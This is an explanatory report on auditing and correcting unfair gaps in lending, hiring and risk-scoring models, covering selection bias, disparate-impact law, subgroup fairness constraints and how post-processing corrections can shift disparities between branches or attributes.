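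## Deciding whether a hidden gap is unfair

It can be hard to tell whether an organisation treated anyone unfairly, even when an auditor has enough data to show that a gap is real. The gap may disappear when the auditor compares only people in the same job or branch. It may come from differences in risk that a lender measured correctly. Or an opposite gap elsewhere may offset it, and people disagree about whether the original gap then matters.

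### How a breakdown can hide discrimination or create a false gap

A causal diagram uses arrows to show what affects what. The composition-only lender had two branches that each treated groups A and B alike, but its overall approval rates differed by 24 percentage points. The gap arose like this:

group → branch → approval

If the auditor compares applicants at the same branch, the gap disappears. What this means depends on why the two groups use different branches. If applicants chose their own branch, the lender can argue that it treated similar people alike. If the lender's call centre sent most of group B's applicants to the strict branch, the lender caused the whole gap, and comparing people within branches hides this. The approval records would be identical in both cases.

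Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971) is a real case of this kind. Duke Power considered employees for promotion only if they had a high school diploma, which excluded most of its Black employees. An auditor who compared only workers with diplomas could have found no racial gap. The US Supreme Court nevertheless held the rule illegal, because a diploma had little to do with job performance. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that the same gap would have been legal if employees had needed a diploma to do the work.

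A breakdown can also create a gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and half of each are highly skilled. The firm hires all the men but only the 50 highly skilled women. It later promotes 60% of its highly skilled employees and 20% of the rest, whatever their sex. The promotion rate is then 40% for men and 60% for women, and an auditor who has only the personnel records might conclude that the firm is biased against men. The diagram is

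sex → hired ← skill → promoted

Sex and skill are unrelated among the applicants. They become related among employees because both affected who was hired. Statisticians call this selection bias.

If the firm then promoted only 40% of its highly skilled women, both sexes would have a promotion rate of 40%. The firm would have discriminated against women twice, yet its promotions would satisfy demographic parity. An auditor therefore can't assume that adding a factor always makes a comparison fairer.

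### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a standard way to give European courts this kind of evidence. They use a measure that Kamiran and colleagues published in 2013, and call it conditional demographic disparity. It exists for a protected group if, among people with some set of attributes R,

the group's share of refusals > the group's share of approvals.

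This is the same as the group having a lower approval rate than everyone else with those attributes. At the composition-only lender, group B accounts for 65% of refusals and 40% of approvals overall. But it accounts for 20% of both among applicants to North and 80% of both among applicants to South, so there is no disparity once R includes the branch.

Wachter and colleagues want courts to see the size of the disparity rather than a pass or fail. They also prefer measuring its size to testing for statistical significance, because a system that decides millions of cases will have statistically significant gaps that are too small to matter. To summarise the whole system, they average the shares from each part, weighted by its number of applicants. For Berkeley, this gives women 42% of admissions and 40% of rejections, a slight advantage.

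However, opposite disparities cancel in this average too. At the lender where North favoured A by 40 points and South favoured B by 40, B gets 33% of North's approvals and 75% of its refusals, and 67% of South's approvals and 25% of its refusals. Averaged across North and South, B's share of both approvals and refusals is 50%, so the summary would show a court no disparity.

### Which factors are legitimate

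The measure doesn't specify which attributes belong in R. Wachter and colleagues leave judges to decide that and how large a disparity is illegal, because they think developers would lack the democratic legitimacy to settle these questions in software.

The choice is hard partly because one factor can reflect both acceptable and unacceptable influences. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of a college that bases admissions on race and test scores. Race affects applicants' schooling, which affects both their preparation and their test scores. The college might accept a racial gap that comes from preparation, but object to one that comes from access to test coaching or from cultural bias in the questions. Because the test score reflects all of these, comparing applicants with equal scores removes the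 whole gap from the comparison, including the part the college objects to.

People also disagree about responsibility for earlier discrimination. An employer can argue that it didn't create unequal schools and needs workers who can do the job. The usual reply is that if every institution accepts the results of the previous one, a single early disadvantage can limit someone's whole career without any institution being held responsible. US employment law takes a middle position by allowing a requirement that causes such a gap only when it is related to the job.

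It seems reasonable to be strictest about factors that the organisation controls. Before a lender uses branch to explain away a gap, it should have to say how applicants came to be at each branch. An employer that uses job grade should have to say how it assigned the grades. An auditor can publish the gap before and after each adjustment, so that readers who reject a factor can still use the audit.

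### Different error rates under the same rule

Equalised odds conditions on the true outcome, but this doesn't avoid these disputes, because error rates can differ between groups even if a lender has an accurate score and uses the same cutoff for everyone. Suppose each applicant has either an 80% or a 20% chance of repaying, and the lender knows which and approves everyone whose chance is 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
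| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with an 80% chance of repaying | 80 | 50 |
| Applicants with a 20% chance of repaying | 20 | 50 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 94% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 20% |

Group A has 68 good borrowers, 64 among its 80 approved applicants and 4 among the rest. Group B has 50, and 40 of them are among its approved applicants. The lender makes the same decision for any two people with the same chance of repaying, yet it misses equalised odds by 30 points.

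Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A lender with a double standard would treat the groups differently at the margin, meaning near the cutoff. Error rates also count people far from the cutoff, whose applications were never in doubt, so they depend partly on how many such people each group has.

The lender could equalise both error rates, at a true positive rate of about 86% and a false positive rate of 46%, but only by applying a double standard. It would have to refuse six or seven of A's applicants who have an 80% chance of repaying and approve 16 of B's who have a 20% chance. About 13 of those 16 would default.

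Corbett-Davies and colleagues show the same thing with survey data on about 15,000 US adults. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the rates are 79% and 67%. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by using a cutoff of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients, but they would miss some higher-risk Asian patients and test some white patients who don't need it.

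They also prove that, for almost every possible set of risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each patient satisfies demographic parity or has equal false positive rates. The proof assumes that people agree on the costs and benefits, that there is no limit on the number of tests, and that testing one person doesn't affect others. Those assumptions fit screening better than college admissions or hiring, where places are limited.

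Infra-marginality becomes a bigger problem as an auditor divides the data more finely, because almost any two subgroups will differ somewhat in risk. An audit that compared error rates for every subgroup at every branch would find many gaps even if the lender applied one accurate standard everywhere.

This defence works only if the score is accurate and measures the right thing. Carey and Wu describe a failure that Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 in a tool US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients face more barriers to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help, and correcting the problem would have raised this to 46.5%.

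An auditor can check part of the defence by comparing people with equal scores. In Broward County, Florida, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. A judge who applied one cutoff to these scores would hold women to a stricter standard.

A score can pass that check and still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are equally accurate for both, but the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. So the auditor also needs to know what information the lender could have used but didn't.

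### When unequal performance is evidence of unfairness

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) works out which gaps to expect from the best possible model, one that gives the true probability of the outcome for people with the same recorded facts. These gaps depend on how the groups differ. The table gives the paper's four basic settings, with medical examples, for a model that doesn't use group membership.

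| Setting | How the groups differ | Equal true and false positive rates expected? | What accounts for gaps in performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | One group is older, but people of the same age have the same risk | No | The risk factors |
| Outcome shift | Ages are the same, but one group has a higher risk at each age | No | Neither risk factors nor outcomes alone |
| Label shift | The disease is more common in one group, but has the same symptoms in both | Yes | The outcomes |
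| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common, but has different symptoms | No | Neither risk factors nor outcomes alone |

Equal error rates are expected only under label shift, and not even then if the best model uses group membership. Using group membership makes that model more accurate, so a developer who improves a model this way can cause it to fail equalised odds when it passed before.

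Equal error rates are also weak evidence that a model is good, because under label shift even a very bad model has them if it ignores group membership. Unequal rates are more informative in that setting. If doctors are confident that a disease has the same symptoms in men and women, and the model doesn't use sex, then unequal true positive rates suggest that the doctors are wrong about the symptoms or that there is a problem with the data.

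To find out what accounts for a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare a subgroup with the whole population after reweighting the population to resemble it:

controlled gap = performance for the subgroup − performance for the reweighted population.

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 60 and 70% of older patients, regardless of sex. If 80% of men and 40% of women are under 60, the model's accuracy is 86% for men and 78% for women. Reweighting the population to match women's ages also gives 78%, so the gap is zero after controlling for age, which accounts for the whole difference. This method is called standardisation, and auditors also use it to compare branches.

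A model can have a controlled gap of zero and still be unacceptable. The developers may have had too little data on older patients, and a better model might be right for 85% of them. Women would benefit most because more of them are older. Reweighting by age can't show whether the model is bad for older people or the disease is hard to predict in them.

Auditors often have data on only some of the people a system affects. If the chance of being in the data depends only on facts that the model uses, the best model for the data is also the best for the whole population. If it depends only on the outcome, the model's risk estimates are wrong for everyone, but people with the same estimate still have the same true risk in every group. The problem is serious when it depends on both outcome and group. One simulation kept 80% of the people without a condition, but only 50% of those with it in one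 group and 25% in the other. Someone with a true risk of 50% would appear to have a risk of about 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. Nobody could detect this from the selected data, because the model would look well calibrated there for both groups.

In their main simulations, Pfohl and colleagues generated data for 70,000 people in each setting and trained models with and without group membership. The results mostly matched the theory. Using group membership improved predictions except under covariate shift and where the other data already revealed a person's group. It often raised either the true positive rate or the true negative rate and lowered the other. Because the simulated data followed the assumed diagrams exactly, these results test the mathematics and are not evidence about how real groups differ.

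They then used Californian census data to predict who earns over $50,000 and who has public health insurance, and compared performance across racial and ethnic groups. For income, recorded facts such as age, education and occupation accounted for much of the difference in performance, and adding race helped only a little. For insurance, those facts generally did not account for the differences, and adding race improved predictions for nearly every group. Because the same kind of gap can have different explanations even within one survey, a developer who blames a gap on differences in the population should have to show it with a test like this.

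They advise reporting ordinary subgroup results alongside controlled ones, and choosing what to control for based on knowledge of how the data arose. Even without that knowledge, the controlled results can still help rule out explanations. All of this assumes that predicting the recorded outcome as accurately as possible is consistent with fairness, which was false for the tool that predicted healthcare costs.

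### Whether cancelled gaps matter

Some gaps survive all of these checks but offset each other. The leading US case on this is the Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Four Black employees of a state welfare agency had been provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the job, they had to pass a selection process that began with a written test, and they failed the test.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
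| --- | --- | --- |
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Promoted | 11 | 35 |
| Promotion rate among those who passed | 42% | 17% |
| Promotion rate among all who took the test | 23% | 14% |

The Black pass rate was 68% of the white one, well short of four-fifths. But about a month before the trial, the state promoted a much larger share of the Black candidates who had passed than of the white ones, so the final result favoured Black candidates. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

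The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids employers to limit the opportunities of "any individual" because of race. Promoting other Black candidates did not help the four who had failed the test. The state could still defend the test, but only by showing that it measured skills the job required.

The majority also cited an earlier case about a company that refused to hire women with preschool children. Women made up 75% to 80% of the people it hired for the job, and the Court still found that the rule violated Title VII unless the company could show that the job required it. That finding is hard to reconcile with the General Motors ruling, which treated the hiring of white women as an answer to Black women's claim of sex discrimination.

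In his dissent, Justice Powell makes a good case for judging the overall result. The plaintiffs had no direct evidence that anyone had discriminated against them. They relied on group statistics from one stage, so Powell thought the employer should be able to answer with group statistics from the whole process. The overall result also determines how many Black supervisors there are. If employers get no credit for making up for a flawed test, they may stop doing so, although the better response is to fix the test.

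A practical argument on the same side is that no lender with dozens of branches could bring every gap to zero. That is a reason to ignore gaps within the margin of error, but not a gap of 40 points at a large branch.

The case against offsetting is stronger for branches than it was in *Teal*. All the Black candidates in Connecticut went through the same process, and before the test they had, on average, a better chance of promotion than white candidates. At the lender with opposite gaps, an applicant from B who uses North has a 40% chance of approval from the start, compared with 80% for an applicant from A. South approves B's applicants at a higher rate than A's, but that doesn't help the applicant at North, and it gives A's applicants at South a complaint too. Someone who knew about the gaps could go to the other branch, but applicants rarely know about them.

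### US disparate-impact law in 2026

*Teal* concerned disparate impact, or harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended the harm. A plaintiff first shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Congress wrote this kind of liability into Title VII in 1991. Plaintiffs must identify the practice responsible unless the parts of the process can't be separated, so the statute, like *Teal*, focuses on individual stages.

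The federal government is now trying to narrow disparate-impact law. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion called the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule unconstitutional. Under the opinion, according to Knappenberger (2026) in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the law covers only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would have to show only that a practice is rational or helpful, and plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

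Several agencies have gone further. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department will treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing cases based on disparate impact, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wants to stop requiring large employers to report their workforce demographics each year, as it has for 60 years, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Without these reports, the government would find it harder to notice disparities.

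None of this repeals the statute or overrules *Teal*. A Justice Department opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind the courts, so employees can still sue. Some states, including California and Illinois, also have their own disparate-impact laws. If courts adopted the department's stricter standard of causation, an overall gap would be weaker evidence, and figures for each stage and branch would matter more to plaintiffs. An employer that offsets a bad test by favouring one race later, as Connecticut did, also risks a claim of intentional discrimination from the people it passes over.

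### Combined grounds in European law

European courts also have to decide whether a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group, and they have measured this inconsistently. Wachter and colleagues find that some courts implicitly check whether the protected group makes up most of the people who lose out and a minority of those who benefit. They call this test "negative dominance". It works for women, who are about half the population, but does not work for small minorities. An employer that refused to hire men with beards would exclude 37% of British men and practically every observant Sikh man, yet only about 2% of the excluded men would be Sikh.

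The same test disadvantages people who combine grounds, such as race and sex. Suppose a company refuses 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. Women are 60% of those refused and 40% of those accepted, which meets the test. Now suppose 30 of the women are Black and 70 are white, and the company refused 60% of each group. If it persuades the court to consider the groups separately, Black women are 18% of those refused and white women 42%. Neither group is a majority of those refused, so neither meets the test. Wachter and colleagues call this defence "divide and conquer". Comparing each group's share of those refused with its share of those accepted avoids the problem, since Black women are 18% of those refused but 12% of those accepted.

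The EU's highest court also directly limited combined claims in 2016, when it ruled against the plaintiff in Parris v. Trinity College Dublin, the pension case about age and sexual orientation. It held that two grounds combined can't amount to discrimination if neither does alone. A lender that penalises only Black women still has gaps by sex and by race, so its applicants might succeed on one ground. But a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women has no overall gap by sex or race, so a Black woman who relied on the overall rates would probably lose.

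The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 has since created an exception for pay. The directive, which member states had to implement by June 2026, recognises discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground. However, it doesn't require employers to collect data on any ground other than sex, so workers may have the right to bring a combined claim but lack the figures to prove it.

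## Correcting a model without moving the disparity elsewhere

After an audit finds a gap, a correction that only makes the overall rates match can leave most of that gap in place and offset it with a gap in the opposite direction at another branch or in another subgroup.

### One cutoff for each group

The simplest correction is post-processing, which changes how the lender turns the model's scores into decisions without changing the model itself. The lender picks a separate cutoff for each group so that the groups' overall rates match. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants at North and 100 at South, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 600. To close the overall gap, it lowers B's cutoff to 580.

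| Approval rate | North, A | North, B | South, A | South, B | Overall, A | Overall, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutoff of 600 for everyone | 70% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Cutoff of 580 for B | 70% | 45% | 50% | 75% | 60% | 60% |

The new cutoff adds 20 approvals for B, which is exactly enough for demographic parity. But only 5 of the 20 applied at North, where B was behind, and 15 applied at South, where B was already ahead. North's gap shrinks from 30 points to 25, while South's grows from 10 to 25. The average size of the gap within a branch rises from 20 points to 25.

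A lower cutoff for B helps applicants who narrowly missed the old one, whichever branch they applied to. The gap at each branch changes by the share of B's applicants there who score between the two cutoffs, and that share may be unrelated to how unequal the branch was. This lender would do better to find out why North approves so few of B's applicants. Cutoffs chosen for equalised odds can have the same problem among good borrowers, bad borrowers or both.

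Separate cutoffs also require the lender to know each person's group when it makes the decision. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models on synthetic data, found that separate cutoffs reduced the equalised odds difference in all 48 runs, but warned that using them requires explicit legal and ethical oversight. In the US, Title VII forbids employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests.

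### Fixing one attribute at a time

Developers can also build a fairness constraint into training. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) asked whether constraining each protected attribute separately would also prevent disparities across combinations of attributes. They trained linear classifiers on four datasets covering crime in US communities, law students, school pupils and incomes. One version of the training equalised false positive rates for each attribute separately, and the other equalised them for every subgroup that a points system can define.

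On three of the datasets, the one-attribute version left much larger weighted gaps than the subgroup version. The exception was the law school data, where it did almost as well. The income data had even fewer protected attributes and still showed a large difference, so having few attributes doesn't explain the exception. On the pupil data, reducing the gaps for single attributes had no consistent effect on subgroups.

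The subgroup constraints lowered accuracy somewhat. On the crime data, the largest weighted gap fell from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup with a weight of 10%, that reduces a 26-point difference in false positive rates to less than 5 points. On the pupil data, the gap fell to zero and the error rate rose by about 2 points. Kearns and colleagues measured these results on the same records they trained on, between 396 and 2,053 per dataset, so the study doesn't show how well the constraints hold for new people.

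*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out that exact demographic parity across every combined subgroup guarantees parity for each attribute. In practice, however, constraints allow some tolerance, and *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives an example in which sparse subgroups meet a subgroup test while one attribute still has a 40-point gap. Developers should therefore check both the combined subgroups and the individual attributes.

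A correction for one attribute can also make another worse. Suppose a lender has four subgroups of equal size:

| | White men | Non-white men | White women | Non-white women | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| After correcting for sex | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% | 0 | 40 |

The correction moves approvals from non-white men to white women, which eliminates the gap by sex but doubles the gap by race.

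Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, describe reject option classification, a common method that tends to move the disparity elsewhere. It changes only the decisions closest to the cutoff, in favour of the disadvantaged group. When the method targets sex, many of the people near the cutoff are non-white men and white women, because each has one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute.

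Researchers tested 11 correction methods on five datasets with four types of model and three fairness metrics, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Correcting for one attribute worsened fairness on the other in 57.5% of cases on average. A method with no systematic effect on the second attribute would worsen fairness on it about half the time, so this figure alone is weak evidence of harm. The decline was both large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases, which is stronger evidence.

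Reject option classification worsened the disparity on the other attribute in 85% of cases, and a method that generates artificial training records to balance the data did so in 88.3%. Post-processing for equalised odds did so in only 22.5%. The problem was worst on a credit-card dataset where the two advantaged groups, by sex and by age, overlapped least. But the correlations between attributes were between −0.07 and 0.10 in all the datasets, so this is weak evidence that overlap explains the harm.

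Correcting for both attributes at once reduced performance only slightly more than correcting for one. Accuracy fell by 2.4% on average instead of 2.1%, although the F1 score, which reflects performance on the rarer outcome better than accuracy does, fell by 1.7% instead of 0.8%. Three of the methods, including reweighting, reduced the largest gap between combined subgroups in at least 90% of cases. Reweighting gives some training records more weight so that group and outcome are no longer related. Leaving out a known protected attribute to preserve accuracy is therefore hard to justify.

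### When a correction only seems to fail, or to work

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's group cutoffs in eight evaluations, two of which used the same data, in areas including criminal justice, bar exams, lending and healthcare. The correction narrowed the demographic parity gap in nine of the 14 combinations of model and evaluation where the gap started above 20 points, and widened it in three of the four where it started below 5 points. Those three increases were at most 2.2 points, and two of them concerned types of business rather than people.

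The five failures among the large gaps came mainly from how the gaps were measured. Fairlearn's score compares the highest group with the lowest, whatever their size. The COMPAS test data had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and one of these two groups had the highest or lowest rate in every COMPAS result. Before any correction, one model had an equalised odds difference of 1.000, the worst possible, but this fell to 0.296 after excluding groups of fewer than 30 people.

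Including or excluding small groups can also change whether a correction appears to work. With every group included, the cutoffs seemed to widen the parity gap of a logistic regression on COMPAS from 54.5 to 71.4 points, but without the small groups they narrowed it from 38.5 to 18.7. Excluding these groups removed four of the five failures. It makes the comparison more stable, but the result no longer shows how the model treats Asian or Native American defendants.

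The fifth failure came from a random forest, a type of model that can nearly memorise its training data. This one was right about 100% of the pupils it had trained on, so cutoffs chosen on those pupils did not suit new ones, and the gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the cutoffs on records the model had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7 points. (The dataset has only 395 pupils, so all three figures are rough.)

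Some apparent successes are also misleading. On data from Lending Club, a US consumer lender, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The correction brought that ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in all four groups, twice the real default rate. Part of the rise may have come from the new cutoffs, which, unlike the original model's, were chosen to maximise balanced accuracy, a measure that gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight.

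In medicine too, *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) found that group-specific cutoffs for opioid treatment sometimes narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white patients while raising the rate for both groups.

A correction can favour the wrong group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested a method that treats the smallest group as the disadvantaged one without checking. When applied to an early-warning system for students, the method changed 706 predictions, all for international students. Their false positive rate was already 56%, compared with 44% for domestic students, and the correction raised it to 77%.

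### Language models trained to be fairer on gender

The pooled results in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* also hid side effects. The researchers trained three small language models released in 2023 and 2024 on 3,847 multiple-choice questions about gender, then tested them on other attributes, such as age, race and physical appearance. They used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a better and a worse answer and makes the better one more likely.

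Half the questions were ambiguous. In one, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is which teacher is good. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The clear version of the question adds the missing facts. The table shows the share of correct answers about physical appearance before and after the gender training.

| Model | All questions | Ambiguous | Clear |
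| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.5% → 80.7% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

Every model improved overall and on every other attribute because gains on clear questions outweighed losses on ambiguous ones, where the models had become more likely to pick a person without evidence. Llama also got significantly worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation, by 5.6 points, and disability, by 4.0 points.

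The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes. It also had no comparison group of models trained on unrelated questions in the same format, so the format, rather than the gender content, could have caused the losses. The Qwen figures need extra caution because the same table contains a p-value of 1.611, and a probability can't exceed 1.

### The learner and the auditor

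The subgroup constraints in the 2018 study came from a method that Kearns and colleagues designed as a game between two programs, a learner that trains classifiers and an auditor that looks for mistreated subgroups. For false positive rates, it works like this:

1. The learner trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible.
2. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap, averaged over all the classifiers so far.
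3. If that gap exceeds the tolerance γ, the costs of errors change. If women under 30 have too high a false positive rate, for example, wrongly approving one of them now costs more, and wrongly approving anyone else costs less.
4. The learner trains another classifier with the new costs, and the auditor searches again.

One round of correction is not enough, because reducing the penalty for some errors can create a gap in another subgroup. In the crime data, the first classifier wrongly predicted high violence more often for mostly white communities. By round 7, mostly Black communities had the higher false positive rate, and by round 13 the gap had reversed again. The swings gradually shrank. After 1,300 rounds, the largest weighted gap had fallen from 0.028 to below 0.0028.

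The finished model makes each decision with a classifier drawn at random from those produced in all the rounds. Kearns and colleagues prove that this model's error rate is within a chosen margin ν of the lowest possible under the constraints, and that no weighted gap exceeds γ by more than a small multiple of ν. The proof assumes that both programs always find the best answer, which no fast program can guarantee, since auditing is as hard as learning. Their formula also requires about 150 billion rounds for 10,000 records, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence.

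In practice, people run a simpler version that uses ordinary regression for both programs and has no useful bound on how many rounds it may need. On the income data, it had not settled after 180,000 rounds. If its auditor misses a subgroup, the model will look fairer than it is, so a developer should check the result with a different search method.

The random mix also allows disparities to cancel again. One classifier may favour a subgroup and another disfavour it, so the average gap is zero. That is defensible if the lender draws a new classifier for each applicant, because everyone then has the same chance of getting the favourable one. If the lender draws one classifier and uses it all year, the guarantee no longer applies to that year's applicants.

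### Mixed-integer training

In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) train a single classifier instead of a random mix. They extend their earlier exact search for the worst subgroup to training, which minimises balanced error while keeping every subgroup's weighted gap at or below γ.

One dataset has 56 million possible subgroups, too many to write out as constraints, so the software starts with none. Each time it finds a candidate classifier, it searches for a subgroup that breaks the limit. If it finds one, it rejects the candidate, adds a constraint for that subgroup and continues. If the search proves that no such subgroup exists, the candidate satisfies every constraint, including those the software never added. In experiments on five Californian census datasets, it never needed more than 47 constraints.

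The guarantee covers only the training data. With 10,000 records each for training and testing, the classifiers kept to the limit almost exactly in training and mostly stayed below 1.5 times the limit in testing. They were only slightly less accurate than classifiers trained without constraints.

The method's main drawback is how much computation it needs. Each run had four hours to train a simple linear classifier, with up to five minutes for each subgroup search, and a search that runs out of time is inconclusive. The method suits small models that people can read, such as decision trees and points systems, and would not scale to a large neural network.

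It often matched or beat the learner-and-auditor software on accuracy while staying within the limit more reliably. On the public health insurance data, that software was less accurate and exceeded the limit even in training. But Němeček and colleagues allowed it at most 2,880 rounds, which may not have been enough.

Neither method directly controls the gap between two groups at the same branch, because both compare each subgroup with the overall rate. If a developer added "branch" to the list of attributes, the software would also push every branch towards the same approval rate. It would be better to limit the difference between the groups' rates at each branch, which mixed-integer software could handle as one more linear constraint per branch.

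### Comparing the old model with the new one

Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017), in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?*, offer a way to find out where a change of model matters. For each subgroup, they calculate

change in gap = gap under the new model − gap under the old model.

The change in a gap between the original and corrected models has the same form as the interaction contrast, with the choice of model in place of a second attribute. Each gap keeps its sign, because a gap that went from +10 to −10 points would otherwise look unchanged.

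Only people who receive different decisions from the two models affect the result. In the cutoff example, the new rule approves an extra 5% of B's applicants at North and 15% at South, and changes nothing for A. The gap, A minus B, therefore changes by −5 points at North and −15 at South. The auditor also needs the original gaps to see that the change reduces A's advantage at North but increases its disadvantage at South.

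Their program finds the relevant subgroups automatically. It tests whether the change in the gap varies with each available characteristic, such as age or sex, and splits the data on the one with the strongest evidence of variation. It repeats this within each piece until the pieces are too small or the differences are no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. Finally, it removes splits where the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

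Chouldechova and G'Sell compared COMPAS with a simple count of past offences on 6,150 Black and white defendants. The two were almost equally accurate, at 66% and 64%, but classified 32% of the defendants differently. Among young men, the racial gap in false positive rates was large for COMPAS and almost zero for the count.

In an invented lending example based on the Adult data, adding race and marital status to a model considerably narrowed the gap between men's and women's approval rates among unmarried graduates, but mostly because far fewer of the men got loans. A table showing only the gaps would have made this look like progress for women.

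### Checks before and after a correction

Before changing anything, a lender should split the overall gap to find out where it comes from. If one branch causes most of it, a correction applied to every branch will probably create gaps elsewhere. The lender should also confirm which group is behind, whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, and whether the law allows the planned correction. It should reserve two sets of records the model has never seen, one for choosing cutoffs and one for the final test.

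After the correction, the lender should compare the corrected and uncorrected models on the final test records. The comparison should report the same subgroup and branch rates as an audit report, because gaps alone can hide a worse outcome for everyone, and it should include attributes that the correction did not target. The lender should also count how many people in each subgroup gained or lost an approval, and set the uncorrected model to the same overall approval rate as the corrected one, to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of approving more or fewer people.

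If the correction uses random choices, the lender should record the random seed. Narla found that identical runs of Fairlearn's cutoffs gave different decisions until the seed was fixed.

These checks need repeating as applicants and models change. Narla suggests a monitor that adds up how far the gap exceeds a tolerance in each period and raises an alert when the total passes a limit. In a simulation, the monitor detected, within eight periods of the change beginning, five corrected models whose gaps had grown back. It missed another whose gap had reached about 13 points, because the total excess over the 10-point tolerance had not yet passed the limit.
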